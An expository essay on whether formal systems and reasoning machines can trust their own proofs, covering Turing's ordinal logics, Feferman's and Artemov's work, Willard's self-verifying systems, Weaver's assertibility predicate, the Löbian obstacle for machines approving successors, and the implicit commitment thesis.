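If the bridge is safe, the program outputs names for 0, 1, 2 and so on, so 3·5^e is a genuine name for ω. If the stress is too high at some step, the program outputs the bad name from that step on, and the system at 3·5^e is inconsistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the system at 3·5^e is consistent, the bridge is safe. The next stage has the consistency of that system as an axiom, so it proves that the bridge is safe.

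The firm can't use this proof, because the designers can write the program for any bridge, and the resulting system will prove that the bridge is safe even if it isn't. If the bridge is unsafe, the system is inconsistent. To rule that out, the designers must know that 3·5^e is a genuine name, which requires knowing that the bridge is safe.

The designers don't need the long sequence of consistency axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only reason for going as far as ω+1 is that ω is the first stage at which they can describe the axioms in an unusual way. They could use the same trick on PA by describing M's axioms as "the axioms of PA, and also 0=1 if the stress ever exceeds the limit". If the bridge is safe, this description picks out exactly PA's axioms. The assumption that the system described this way is consistent looks like the modest assumption that PA is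 consistent, but it also implies that the bridge is safe.

Turing saw this himself. He wrote that "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value", and gave the example of Fermat's last theorem, which was still unproved. If the theorem was true, his method could prove it, but only by assuming that a certain formula represented an ordinal, which amounted to assuming the theorem.

Turing also proved that, for almost any reasonable system of names, the logic cannot be complete if the theorems at each stage depend only on the ordinal and not on the name chosen for it. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simple reason why no single name for ω+1 is enough to prove all simple universal truths. The system at that stage would be a consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program can list, and no such system proves all those truths.

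### Intuition and ingenuity

Turing expected the sequence to still require judgement. He divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition means making spontaneous judgements, without conscious reasoning, that are often but not always correct. Ingenuity means arranging propositions and diagrams so that the intuitive steps are easy. Before Gödel, some people hoped that a finite number of formal rules could replace all intuitive judgements. Turing concluded that no formal logic could do this, and looked for a way to confine intuition to one part of the reasoning.

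In Turing's systems, intuition is needed to judge that a formula represents an ordinal. Everything else is mechanical, and a machine with enough time could do it by searching through all proofs. Turing wanted such a logic to show clearly which steps use intuition, and to put as little strain on intuition as possible. He also thought it essential that the results be correct beyond reasonable doubt whenever the intuitive steps are correct.

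The second aim is hard to meet. Turing notes that judging a formula to represent an ordinal is equivalent to judging that some statement about numbers is true, and his completeness proof shows that this statement can be as hard to settle as the theorem one wants. The last condition also excludes some of the sequences he had studied. One started from a strong system called P, and he thought using it as a foundation would be "most unsound", because nobody knew whether all of P's theorems about numbers were true. If M's first system is doubtful, adding stages to it does not remove the doubt.

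### Feferman's completeness theorem

Turing hoped to go beyond simple universal sentences to those of the form "for every x there is a y such that...", where a program can check the part after "such that". An example is "However long the bridge has been swaying, it will be still at some later step". Solomon Feferman proved in 1962 that this is possible if each stage adds uniform reflection, but not if each stage adds only local reflection.

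To see why local reflection fails, consider an ideal system U whose axioms are PA's axioms and every true simple universal sentence. No program could list them all. Suppose U proves everything provable at a certain stage. The next stage adds the axiom "if φ is provable at the earlier stage, then φ" for each φ. If the earlier stage proves φ, then so does U, and the new axiom follows. If the earlier stage doesn't prove φ, then "no number codes a proof of φ at that stage" is a true simple universal sentence, so it is an axiom of U, and the new axiom follows from it. So no stage proves anything that U doesn't. Since U doesn't prove every true sentence of the form Turing wanted, the stages don't either.

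Uniform reflection gets further because it lets M generalise. As *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains, Feferman used it to imitate a rule that takes infinitely many premises, φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, and concludes that φ holds of every number. M can't write down infinitely many proofs, but with uniform reflection it only has to prove that an earlier stage has them all. Feferman showed that if this is repeated along a carefully chosen name, every true sentence of arithmetic is provable at some stage before ω^ω^(ω+1).

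His proof is famously intricate, with programs that refer to themselves in ever more entangled ways. Pakhomov and colleagues give a much simpler one, which uses an ordering in place of Kleene's names. It has three steps:

1. From any sentence φ, they construct a program that puts certain numbers in order. The numbers code finite attempts to spell out how φ could be false, and each attempt comes after all its own extensions. If φ is false, some attempt has an endless series of extensions, which gives an endless descent in the ordering. If φ is true, there is no endless descent, and the ordering represents an ordinal.
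2. PA proves φ if we add the principle of induction along this ordering.
3. If M adds uniform reflection once for each place in the ordering, and once more at the end, it can prove that principle.

Pakhomov and colleagues prove the last step using Löb's theorem, which is usually an obstacle to self-trust. By this theorem, to prove a claim in PA, it is enough to show in PA that the claim follows from its own provability.

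PA can prove that the program produces an ordering, but whether the ordering has an endless descent depends on whether φ is true. So anyone who wants to be sure that reflection can legitimately be repeated along the ordering must already know that φ is true. Feferman's theorem has the same circularity as Turing's, although it covers all of arithmetic.

Pakhomov and colleagues also work out how many steps are enough. In the table, the dots stand for something a program can check.

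| Form of the true sentence | Steps along a suitable ordering | Steps with Kleene's names |
|---|---|---|
| For every x, ... | 2 | at most ω+1 |
| For every x there is a y such that for every z, ... | ω+1 | at most ω²+1 |
| The same with two more alternations | ω²+1 | at most ω³+1 |

These numbers are surprisingly small, and they have little to do with difficulty. Even the hardest open problem of the first form needs only two steps if it is true. The number of steps does reflect how strong a system is when the names for ordinals are natural, meaning chosen without any particular theorem in mind. But then M is no longer guaranteed to reach a given truth.

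Fixing a single route through Kleene's names and following it to the end wouldn't help either. Some routes lead to every truth of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that a formula can't define such a route, even if it begins "there is a set of numbers such that" and continues in ordinary arithmetic. Along other routes, M could repeat uniform reflection through all the ordinals that have names and still miss a true simple universal sentence, according to a result by Feferman and Clifford Spector that Franzén (2003) cites in *Consistency of formal systems*.

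### Taking only the steps one has justified

An obvious remedy is to make M check the names itself. In an autonomous progression, M may move to the stage named a only if it has proved, at a stage it has already reached, that a is a genuine name. Georg Kreisel proposed this in 1960, and Feferman developed it. M's language needs extra vocabulary for this, because PA can't directly express "this ordering has no endless descent", which is a claim about all infinite sequences.

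The rule blocks the trick with the bridge because the program's limit is a genuine name only if the bridge is safe. M would have to prove that the bridge is safe before it could move to the stage where it can prove this.

A milder form of the trick still works. Franzén (2003), in *Progressions of theories*, considers the sequence that starts from PA and adds consistency statements along the natural names for ordinals below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), …. For any stage α in this sequence, M can find a name for ω+1 that it is allowed to use and whose system proves that T_α is consistent, even if α is far larger than ω+1. For example, M can write a program that outputs 0, 1, 2 and so on while it searches for a contradiction in T_α, and switches to names for α, α+1 and so on if it finds one. Both series are genuine, so M can prove that the limit is genuine without knowing whether the program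 will ever switch. If T_α were inconsistent, the limit system would contain it and be inconsistent too. So when M adds the axiom that the limit system is consistent, it can prove that T_α is consistent. The number of steps is therefore still a poor measure of what M has achieved. Franzén thinks this doesn't matter to the theory of knowledge, where the important point is that we can argue that our mathematical knowledge potentially extends to whatever the autonomous stages prove.

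How far M can go depends on where it starts and what each step adds. Kreisel used one autonomous progression to describe finitism, the elementary reasoning about finite objects that Hilbert wanted to rely on, and found that it stops at ε₀. PA has the same limit. It proves induction along the natural ordering for every ordinal below ε₀ but not for ε₀ itself. Another progression describes predicative mathematics, which doesn't allow a set to be defined by referring to a totality that includes it. Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently showed in the 1960s that this progression stops at a much larger ordinal, Γ₀.

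It stops because no stage below Γ₀ proves that a name for Γ₀ is genuine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strength of a stage in the predicative progression grows by a function that Oswald Veblen introduced in 1908. After ω^α steps, M can justify names for ordinals up to V(α), which is usually far beyond the point it has reached. M can then go to those stages and justify names for still larger ordinals. But if α is below Γ₀, so is V(α), so M can get as close to Γ₀ as it likes without reaching it. Someone who accepts every stage can combine them all and assume that the result is consistent, but M has not proved that it may take this step.

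*Truth and Turing* describes autonomous progressions as having a "more self-justifying flavour". They require M to justify how far it goes, but not where it starts or why each step should lead from one correct system to another. If M started from Solovay's system, it could easily prove that 1 names an ordinal. It would then be allowed to add the axiom that Solovay's system is consistent, and the resulting contradiction would let it prove that every number names an ordinal.

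## Can a machine avoid the limit by weakening its logic or its idea of correctness?

M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system and sends a signal whenever it proves that a design is safe. When a signal arrives, M knows only that a proof exists. It can't conclude from this that the design is safe, for the same reason that it couldn't rely on a copy's verdicts. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, points out that this is odd, because M can ask for the proof and already knows that every line will pass, but it must still check them all before it can act.

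M can get into the same position without an assistant. Let φ be the sentence that no PA-proof of 0=1 has fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ symbols. M can prove in a few lines that φ is provable. If φ is true, checking every string below that length would prove it, and if φ is false, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ. But M's proof of φ itself would be far too long to write down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff raised this problem in 2013 for machines that build or approve their successors. Suppose M acts only after proving that the act will achieve its goal, and it could hand over to a faster machine that follows the same rule. M can't predict which acts the successor will choose, only that the successor will first prove that each one achieves the goal. To approve the successor, M needs □φ → φ for every φ of the form "this act achieves the goal", and Löb's theorem rules that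 out.

M can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, just as a machine on T₁ can rely on copies of the old M. If "safe" means that the stress stays below the limit at every step, a machine on T₅ can approve a successor on T₄, which can approve one on T₃, and so on down to PA. Yudkowsky compared this loss of strength to the shortening of a telomere, the cap on a chromosome, as cells divide. A machine that starts from T_ω can approve a successor on any Tₙ, so it can choose any finite number of generations to follow. But each successor has a weaker system than the one before, which is the opposite of what is needed for a machine meant to build successors that reason better than it does.

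The online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that M should believe its logic is sound, but hold that belief outside the logic, as a belief about how the logic's symbols relate to the world. M could then accept a proof from any source. A commenter objected that this only gives M a larger system, so that M could trust machines that use the old logic but not machines that share its extra belief, including itself. The essay's author replied that the assistant doesn't need the extra belief. That is true of an assistant that only proves theorems, but a successor will need the belief to trust assistants of its own.

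### Changing what licenses an act

Weaver first considers a much simpler repair. The engineers have given M a list of sentences that license acts, such as "the design is safe" for building the bridge. They can add the rule that whenever φ licenses an act, □φ licenses it too. M still can't infer from the assistant's signal that the design is safe, but it may build the bridge anyway. The rule also covers proofs too long for M to write down.

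The repair fails in two cases. In the first, the sentence that licenses the act is a generalisation, ∀xφ(x). M may be able to prove that each instance is provable, ∀x□φ(x), but not ∀xφ(x) or □∀xφ(x). Let φ(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0=1". M can prove that every instance is provable. If x doesn't code such a proof, M can verify this by calculation. If x does, M is inconsistent and proves everything. But ∀xφ(x) is the consistency formula, which M can't prove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether some system could always move from ∀x□φ(x) to ∀xφ(x). Weaver's example shows that no consistent system of this strength can, because such a system would prove its own consistency.

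In the second case, which Weaver credits to Cameron Freer, M proves "φ or □φ". Either half would permit the act, but M may be unable to prove either one. For example, M can prove "either I am consistent or I can prove that I am", since an inconsistent system proves everything. If PA is sound, M cannot prove either half on its own.

If the engineers told M to ignore the words "I can prove that" wherever they occur in a licence, M would conclude that it is inconsistent. M can prove Gödel's theorem about itself, "if I can prove that I am consistent, then I can prove that 0=1". Without the references to proof, this becomes "if I am consistent, then 0=1", which amounts to "I am inconsistent".

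### Arithmetic without multiplication

If M can't gain self-trust by changing its licences, perhaps it should reason in a different system. Adding the axiom R, which says that the system containing it is consistent, makes PA inconsistent, but a weaker system might remain consistent. Dan Willard spent decades finding out how weak the system has to be. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard (2001) calls a system self-justifying if it proves its own consistency and is in fact consistent. Any system with an axiom like R proves its own consistency, but adding the axiom usually makes the system inconsistent.

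Gödel's argument requires a system to prove that whenever one proof exists, certain longer proofs with much larger codes also exist. PA can do this because it proves that any two numbers have a sum and a product. Multiplication produces large numbers much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, while repeated doubling gives 4, 8, 16 and 32. None of Willard's systems assumes that every product exists, and some don't assume that every sum exists. They use seven functions, including subtraction, division and logarithms, whose results are never larger than the largest input.

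These systems can still treat "x times y is z" as a relation between three numbers. They can prove that if x times y is z, then y times x is z, but not that every two numbers have a product. Willard designed them to prove, in this restricted vocabulary, a counterpart of every simple universal sentence that PA proves.

What a system can prove about itself also depends on what counts as a proof. In an ordinary proof, you can prove a lemma and then use it. Semantic tableaux, one of the methods Willard studies, don't allow this, so their proofs are often much longer. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, sorts systems by what they assume to exist. The table gives the results for systems with reasonably natural axioms.

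| What the system assumes to exist | What it can prove about its own consistency |
|---|---|
| A next number for every number, all sums and all products | Neither kind below |
| A next number for every number and all sums | In some systems, that tableau proves never lead to a contradiction |
| None of these | In some systems, that ordinary proofs never lead to a contradiction |

The main limit comes from Pudlák, who showed in 1985 that if a consistent system includes a few basic axioms about successors, sums and products, it can't prove that ordinary proofs from its axioms never lead to a contradiction. Solovay extended this in 1994 to systems that assume only that every number has a next one, as long as addition and multiplication, treated as relations, obey the usual laws. So if a consistent machine keeps those laws and proves its own consistency in the usual sense, it can't assume that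 every number has a next one.

Willard's systems can't prove full local reflection either, but some prove a restricted form of it. If such a system proves a sentence, it can conclude that the sentence holds for all "tangible" numbers. On one of Willard's definitions, a number is tangible if some number exceeds it by at least two. Every number is tangible in this sense, but the system can't prove that, so it can't remove the restriction.

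The restriction applies only to "for every" sentences. When one of these systems proves that a number with some easily checked property exists, it can trust the proof completely. This reverses the situation in PA, where consistency guarantees that the simple universal sentences M proves are true, but not the existential ones. A machine of Willard's kind could fully trust its proof that the swaying drops below the threshold at some step, but it could trust its proof that the stress stays below the limit at every step only for steps of tangible size.

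*An Unusual Reflection Principle for Self Justifying Logics* (Willard, 2012) also describes a method, going back to Pudlák, for keeping multiplication. Some systems with finitely many axioms can define a collection of numbers that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. They can prove that no number in this collection codes a tableau proof of 0=1. Every ordinary number belongs to the collection, but these systems can't prove that it does. PA could prove it by induction, so the method works only for systems with much less induction than PA.

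Willard wanted to explain how people find the energy to think if no conventional system can assume its own consistency. He answered that a thinker can assume that what she proves holds for numbers of reasonable size. This doesn't seem to describe people, who trust their own reasoning and also believe that every number has a next one. Willard admits that his systems are awkward, and argues that a paradox of this kind has no perfect solution.

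Willard's systems also assume their own consistency as an axiom rather than giving grounds for it, and he calls the result an "almost instinctive form of faith". We know that the axiom introduces no contradiction because Willard proved this outside the systems themselves, assuming that the stronger system whose theorems his own system borrows is consistent.

### Building consistency into the definition of proof

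M can instead keep all of PA and change the definition of a proof. In 1936, Rosser used a modified definition to strengthen Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. A number p is a *Rosser proof* of φ if p codes a proof of φ and no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. If a sentence and its negation both have ordinary proofs, only the one whose proof has the smallest code counts as proved.

M can prove that 0=1 has no Rosser proof. Let k be the code of M's proof that 0 is not equal to 1. A proof of 0=1 with a code larger than k doesn't count as a Rosser proof, and M can check one by one that no number up to k codes a proof of 0=1. If M is consistent, it never proves both a sentence and its negation, so every proof is a Rosser proof. But M can't prove this, because it could then prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to Rosser proofs, since Rosser's definition violates at least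 one of the three provability conditions.

In a 1960 paper, Solomon Feferman changed the description of the axioms instead. Suppose M lists its axioms and counts an axiom as genuine only if it and all the axioms before it are jointly consistent. M can then prove that the genuine axioms never lead to a contradiction. A proof of 0=1 could use only finitely many of them, and the last of these on the list would not be genuine, because the axioms up to that point would be inconsistent. M can also prove that each particular axiom of PA is genuine, because PA proves that each finite part of itself is consistent. But M can't prove that all its axioms are genuine.

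These definitions make consistency provable by leaving out whatever would violate it. Many inconsistent systems also pass Rosser's test, because their first proof that 0 is not equal to 1 comes before their first proof of 0=1. The firm could build a machine that checks each new theorem against all smaller proofs before listing it. That machine would never list both a sentence and its negation, even if PA were inconsistent. But its answers would depend on which proofs had smaller codes, and it could list φ, φ → χ and ¬χ together. The firm wanted to know whether it can trust M's ordinary proofs, and M's proof about Rosser proofs gives it no information about that.

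### One proof for each derivation

The logician Sergei Artemov keeps PA and the ordinary definition of a proof, but changes what counts as proving consistency. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024; published in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in 2025) treats consistency as an infinite series of sentences: 0 does not code a proof of 0=1, 1 does not code a proof of 0=1, and so on. A *selector proof* of such a series has two parts. The selector is a program that takes a number n and outputs a proof of the nth sentence. The verifier is a single proof that the selector works for every n.

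A simple example is T_ω, which combines PA with the consistency axioms of all the systems Tₙ. Given any derivation in T_ω, we can find an n such that the derivation uses only axioms of Tₙ. The consistency of Tₙ is an axiom of T_ω, so the derivation doesn't end in 0=1. T_ω can carry out this reasoning for each derivation and prove that the method always works, but it can't prove the formula that expresses its own consistency.

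PA has no such axioms, so Artemov uses the fact that arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. No single definition covers every derivation, so the selector chooses one that covers all the lines of the derivation it is given. It then constructs a proof that every line is true by this definition and that 0=1 is false by it, so 0=1 cannot be one of the lines. M can prove that the selector always succeeds.

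Artemov argues that mathematicians often use selector proofs. The textbook proof that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial shows how to calculate the coefficients for any given pair, and PA then proves the equation for that pair. He thinks that if we accept this as a proof in arithmetic, we should accept his proof of consistency too. He considers the usual consistency formula too strong because PA's axioms also hold in structures with elements beyond the ordinary numbers, and the formula covers those elements too. But "the stress stays below the limit at every step" also covers them, and engineers don't treat that sentence as too strong to express safety.

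In a mailing-list discussion of an early version, Heck's *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) showed that little is needed to prove ∀x□φ(x), where φ(x) is again "x does not code a proof of 0=1". A fragment of PA proves this about every system that contains some basic arithmetic, even PA with 0=1 as an extra axiom, by the same reasoning from two cases that M used. Artemov (2019), replying under the same title, called this a misunderstanding because he had discussed that notion only to contrast it with his own proposal.

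The difference lies in the selector, but a bad selector is also easy to write. One such selector checks whether x codes a proof of 0=1. If not, it outputs the calculation that confirms this. If so, it uses that proof to derive "x does not code a proof of 0=1". M can prove that this program works for every x. Artemov gives this example and rejects it because the second output is a fake. He requires that a selector proof of consistency also be a convincing informal argument. Some might complain that this requirement brings in a judgement from outside. Artemov (2026) replies in *Provability of Consistency* that Gödel's theorem also depends on one, to establish that the usual formula expresses consistency and Rosser's does not.

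This is a fair reply to logicians who want to know what the theorem means, but it helps M less. The formal part of the proof would exist even if M's system were inconsistent, so the assurance has to come from the informal argument, which relies on the truth of M's axioms. Artemov shows that every extension of PA in the same language has a selector proof of its own consistency. This includes Solovay's system, which also proves the formula stating that it is inconsistent. He acknowledges that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the system.

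*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that PA has a selector proof of a system's consistency exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then so is that system". For PA itself, this condition is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". The result leaves open whether all these selectors would meet Artemov's informal requirement. It shows that selector proofs could be useful for comparing systems, and Gadsby finds infinitely many sound extensions of PA whose consistency PA can prove in this way. T₁ is not one of them, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently in 2019.

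Grobner (2026) extends the method to standard set theory in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, where it still doesn't yield a single sentence asserting consistency. Artemov now concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only selectors whose proofs all draw on the same finite set of axioms. He also argues that no logical barrier prevents machines from verifying their own derivations.

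We can test that last claim on M's assistant. Suppose the assistant signals that it has proved that the stress stays below the limit at every step. If the stress did reach the limit at some step, M could turn the assistant's proof into a proof of 0=1. M has to rule out such a proof, but it has only a description of the proof, not its code. From the selector proof, M learns that it is provable that this proof doesn't end in 0=1, but M would need reflection to conclude that it actually doesn't. If M had the whole derivation, it could read the last line. Selector proofs add no theorems to PA, so Löb's theorem still applies, and M still can't act on the signal without seeing the proof.

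### Assertible, but not therefore true

Weaver's solution is to give M a new notion of correctness. A sentence is *assertible* if there is a perfect rational justification for it. This is not the same as having a proof in a particular formal system, so Weaver doesn't define it in arithmetic. He adds a new symbol to M's language, here W, and lays down axioms for it:

- W(φ ∧ χ) holds exactly when W(φ) and W(χ) both hold, and W(φ ∨ χ) exactly when at least one of them does.
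- W(∀xφ(x)) holds exactly when W(φ(x)) holds for every x.
- If W(φ(x)) holds for some x, then W(∃xφ(x)) holds.
- If W(φ → χ) and W(φ) hold, then so does W(χ).
- φ → W(φ), for every φ. Weaver calls this *capture*.

Weaver leaves out the converse of capture, W(φ) → φ, which he calls *release*. Accepting release would mean affirming that all justifications are valid, including any that rely on release, and he considers this circular. He also doesn't assume that every sentence containing W is either true or false, so for these sentences M has to use intuitionistic logic, which lacks the law of excluded middle.

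A sentence L that is equivalent to ¬W(L) shows why both omissions matter. If L holds, then W(L) follows by capture, but L also implies ¬W(L), so M concludes ¬L. With release, W(L) would imply L, so M could also conclude ¬W(L). That is equivalent to L, so M would be inconsistent. With the law of excluded middle, M could prove W(0=1). With neither principle, M can still prove ¬L, but neither of these results follows.

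Weaver adds one more axiom, that all the axioms so far are assertible. M can now prove that everything it proves is assertible:

∀y(Prov(y) → W(y))

The proof is by induction on the length of M's proofs. The axioms are assertible, the extra axiom is assertible by capture, and the rules of inference preserve assertibility. The argument closely resembles the proof of global reflection for PA with a truth predicate, except that here M proves the result about the system it is using. M can also prove that its consistency is assertible. It has already proved that, for every x, it can prove that x does not code a proof of 0=1. So each of these sentences is assertible, and by the axiom for "for every", so is their generalisation.

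To let M act on these results, Weaver revises the licences again so that whenever φ licenses an act, W(φ) does too. When the assistant signals that it has proved a design safe, M can conclude that "the design is safe" is assertible, and build it. The revision also handles the two cases that defeated the simpler repair. From ∀x□φ(x), M gets ∀xW(φ(x)) and then W(∀xφ(x)). From "φ or □φ", it gets W(φ) in either case. The new rule also doesn't license the absurd conclusion that M is inconsistent, because M can't delete W from inside an "if ... then" sentence.

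M still can't infer that the design is safe. The axioms also don't force W to mean anything like "justified". Like the truth predicate T without its axioms, W could mean "is a sentence". Weaver observes that any structure that satisfies M's original axioms still satisfies the axioms once W is added, even if W holds of every sentence, including 0=1. So M can't prove that 0=1 is not assertible. M does prove that all its theorems are assertible, but this doesn't rule out that some of them are false.

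Weaver proves from outside that the new licences are safe if M's original system is sound, because the enlarged system then never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency isn't enough. Solovay's system is consistent but proves that 0=1 is provable, so with Weaver's axioms it also proves that 0=1, and every other sentence, is assertible. A machine using it would therefore have a licence to build every bridge. The simpler repair carries the same risk. In both cases, the engineers who write the licences let the machine act on a proof that a sentence is "assertible" or "provable", and they need to trust M's axioms to do so.

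In earlier work, Weaver allowed release as a rule, which lets M conclude φ once it has proved W(φ). If M adds this rule, it can conclude that the system without the rule is consistent, but it can't conclude that the new system is. A machine that moves from PA to T₁ is in the same position.

Successors remain a harder case than assistants. An assistant only reports proofs, and M decides what to do about them. If a successor acts for itself, M has to approve in advance every judgement it will make. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by letting the second machine think but not act. If it must act, he offers a construction in which M may act once it has proved that the act makes W(W(...W(goal))) true, with k₁ occurrences of W. Its successor needs k₂ occurrences and the next machine k₃, with an endless series of axioms k₁ = k₂ + 1, k₂ = k₃ + 1, and so on. Each machine can approve the next because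 capture and the theorem about assertibility account for the one extra W.

No ordinary whole numbers satisfy all these axioms, since a whole number can't go down by 1 forever. But any finite selection of them can be satisfied, so the whole list is consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of k₁ as an unspecified, very large number. In effect, he gives M a telomere of unstated length that shortens with every generation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found two other endless sequences of machines that approve their successors without falling below a chosen strength. Weaver thinks some such artifice is probably unavoidable as long as each machine must prove that the next one will succeed. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops that requirement and studies machines that choose by expected utility.

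## Does accepting a system already commit a reasoner to its correctness?

When the designers moved M from PA to T₁, they added the consistency of PA as a new premise. Many logicians think that anyone who accepts PA is already committed to its consistency and its reflection principles, even though PA proves neither. This view is called the *implicit commitment thesis*.

In the 2024 book manuscript *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences*, the philosopher Leon Horsten traces the idea that accepting a system commits you to its correctness to Gödel, who said in 1946 that examining a formal system yields new axioms "exactly as evident and justified" as the old ones. In 1960 the logician John Myhill argued that once you state the methods you use in arithmetic, you have to admit that they can't prove 0=1. Feferman wrote in 1962 that reflection principles express "a certain trust" in a system, and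 in 1988 that one ought to accept them, "on the same fundamental grounds", when one accepts the system. On this view, anyone who accepts PA should also accept reflection, and needs no further reason to do so. This is puzzling, because reflection doesn't follow from PA.

### From the axioms to reflection

The obvious argument that accepting PA commits a reasoner to its correctness is the proof of global reflection, which goes from the truth of PA's axioms to the truth of its theorems. But that proof needs a truth predicate. Brauer (2022), in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, objects that the commitment is then no longer implicit, because reflection follows from PA together with a theory of truth, and we need a reason to accept that theory.

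Brauer argues from *mathematical certainty* instead. A reasoner is mathematically certain of a sentence if she has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Philosophical worries about whether numbers exist don't count. If a number has passed a probabilistic test for being prime, she still has mathematical grounds for doubt, because the test has a known error rate. The argument goes as follows:

1. The reasoner is mathematically certain of the axioms, under a description that she recognises as listing what she accepts. So there is no plausible scenario in which an axiom fails.
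2. Grounds for doubting a consequence of the axioms are also grounds for doubting the axioms. So there is no plausible scenario in which all the axioms hold but something provable from them fails.
3. To doubt □φ → φ, she would need a plausible scenario in which φ is provable from the axioms but fails.
4. By 1 and 2, there is no such scenario, so she can be certain of □φ → φ.

The second step is less obvious than it looks, because □φ is a sentence about code numbers. If PA is consistent, so is Solovay's system, and so some structure satisfies all of PA's axioms and □(0=1) but not 0=1. The "proof" of 0=1 in this structure has a code larger than every ordinary number. Brauer could reply that the structure is not a plausible scenario, because by "number" we mean only the ordinary ones. That seems right, but PA's axioms don't rule out the larger ones, so the argument relies on something the reasoner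 understands beyond the axioms.

Perhaps accepting PA just means being willing to assert whatever it proves. The philosopher Neil Tennant suggested that reflection principles express this willingness. Horsten points out that the willingness corresponds to a rule that lets M conclude φ once it has proved □φ. If PA is sound, the rule gives M no new theorems and doesn't let it prove its consistency. The conditional □φ → φ is stronger, because M can use it without having proved □φ.

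### The finitist's refusal

Walter Dean, who gave the thesis its name, argued in 2015 that one can reasonably accept a theory and nothing more. He calls a theory *epistemically stable* if there is a coherent rationale for accepting it that doesn't oblige anyone to accept statements the theory can't prove. His main example is a finitist who accepts primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). PRA defines functions such as addition, multiplication and exponentiation by giving the value at 0 and a rule for computing each later value from the one before. It has no quantifiers, only formulas with variables such as x + y = y + x, and it allows induction only for such formulas. The philosopher William Tait argued in 1981 that finitist mathematics is exactly what PRA can prove.

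Nicolai and Piazza (2018), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, explain why the finitist would have to accept all of PA's induction axioms if she also accepted uniform reflection. For convenience, they use a weak arithmetic with quantifiers. Take any formula φ(x), and let A be the assumption that φ(0) holds and that φ(x) always implies φ(x+1). For each number n, we can prove "if A, then φ(n)" by applying the second part of A n times. The weak arithmetic can prove that such a proof exists for every n. Uniform reflection then gives "for every n, if A, then φ(n)", which is PA's induction axiom for φ. With these axioms, the finitist could define functions, such as Ackermann's, that grow faster than any function PRA can define.

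The mathematician Edward Nelson was stricter than Tait's finitist and doubted even that 2ⁿ exists for every n. Nicolai and Piazza show that someone with his views can't accept uniform reflection even for pure logic, whose proofs use no arithmetical axioms, because adding it to a theory Nelson could accept would again yield all of PA.

Horsten replies that the finitist can't state the reflection principle, because "there is a proof of φ" contains a quantifier. A reasoner may have no obligation to accept a principle she doesn't find meaningful. Brauer replies that the finitist has no description of PRA as a whole that she could recognise as a list of what she accepts. Both replies save the thesis by restricting who it applies to.

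Arguments that accepting PA commits a reasoner to its correctness don't work for Daniel Isaacson, who holds that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths we can see from our grasp of the whole numbers alone. He understands the reflection principles for PA and thinks they are true, but says we need further concepts to see this, so we don't accept them on the same grounds as PA. Brauer concedes that this position undermines the fully general thesis, and defends a slightly weaker version for reasoners like us. Dean also points out that uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to induction up to the ordinal ε₀, and asks why everyone who accepts PA should have reasons to accept that induction. Horsten finds this less convincing, because one of two provably equivalent principles can still be more basic than the other.

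### A smaller commitment

Nicolai and Piazza want a version of the thesis that even the finitist can accept. They divide the commitment into a fixed core and a variable part that depends on why one accepts the system. The core for a system S consists of the usual axioms for a truth predicate T and the statement that all the non-logical axioms of S are true. One can derive from the core that the step from φ and φ → χ to χ preserves truth. One can also derive, for each law of propositional logic, such as "φ or not φ", that all its instances are true.

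The core doesn't imply that every theorem of S is true, or even that S is consistent. The proof of global reflection uses induction for formulas that contain T, and the core excludes this induction. Graham Leigh proved in 2015 that if S contains a modest amount of arithmetic, the core adds no new theorems in the language of S. The variable part is empty for Isaacson, but for Feferman it includes induction for formulas with T, which makes the resulting theory much stronger than PA.

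The core avoids Dean's objection because it is weak. M could state that PA's axioms are true, but it couldn't rely on a copy's verdicts. It is also unclear whether the finitist could accept the core, because the truth axioms cover sentences with quantifiers, and she doesn't consider those sentences meaningful.

### Two principles that imply reflection

Łełyk and Nicolai derive all of uniform reflection from two principles, each of which seems harmless on its own. They write I(S) for the implicit commitments of a system S and use a very weak arithmetic to compare systems.

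- *Invariance*: if the weak arithmetic proves that a fast program can turn any proof in S into a proof of the same sentence in S′, then I(S) is part of I(S′).
- *Generalisation* (their own name for it is Reflection): if the weak arithmetic proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of S, then ∀xφ(x) is in I(S).

The derivation of uniform reflection for a formula φ starts from the sentences "if p codes a PA-proof of φ(n), then φ(n)", one for each pair of numbers p and n. PA proves every one of them. If p codes such a proof, PA proves φ(n), and if it doesn't, PA proves by calculation that it doesn't. Adding all these sentences to PA as axioms therefore yields no new theorems. By Generalisation, someone who accepts the enlarged list of axioms is committed to uniform reflection for φ, the claim that for all p and n, if p codes a PA-proof of φ(n), then φ(n). By Invariance, someone who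 accepts PA is committed to it too, because every proof from the enlarged list can be turned into a proof in PA.

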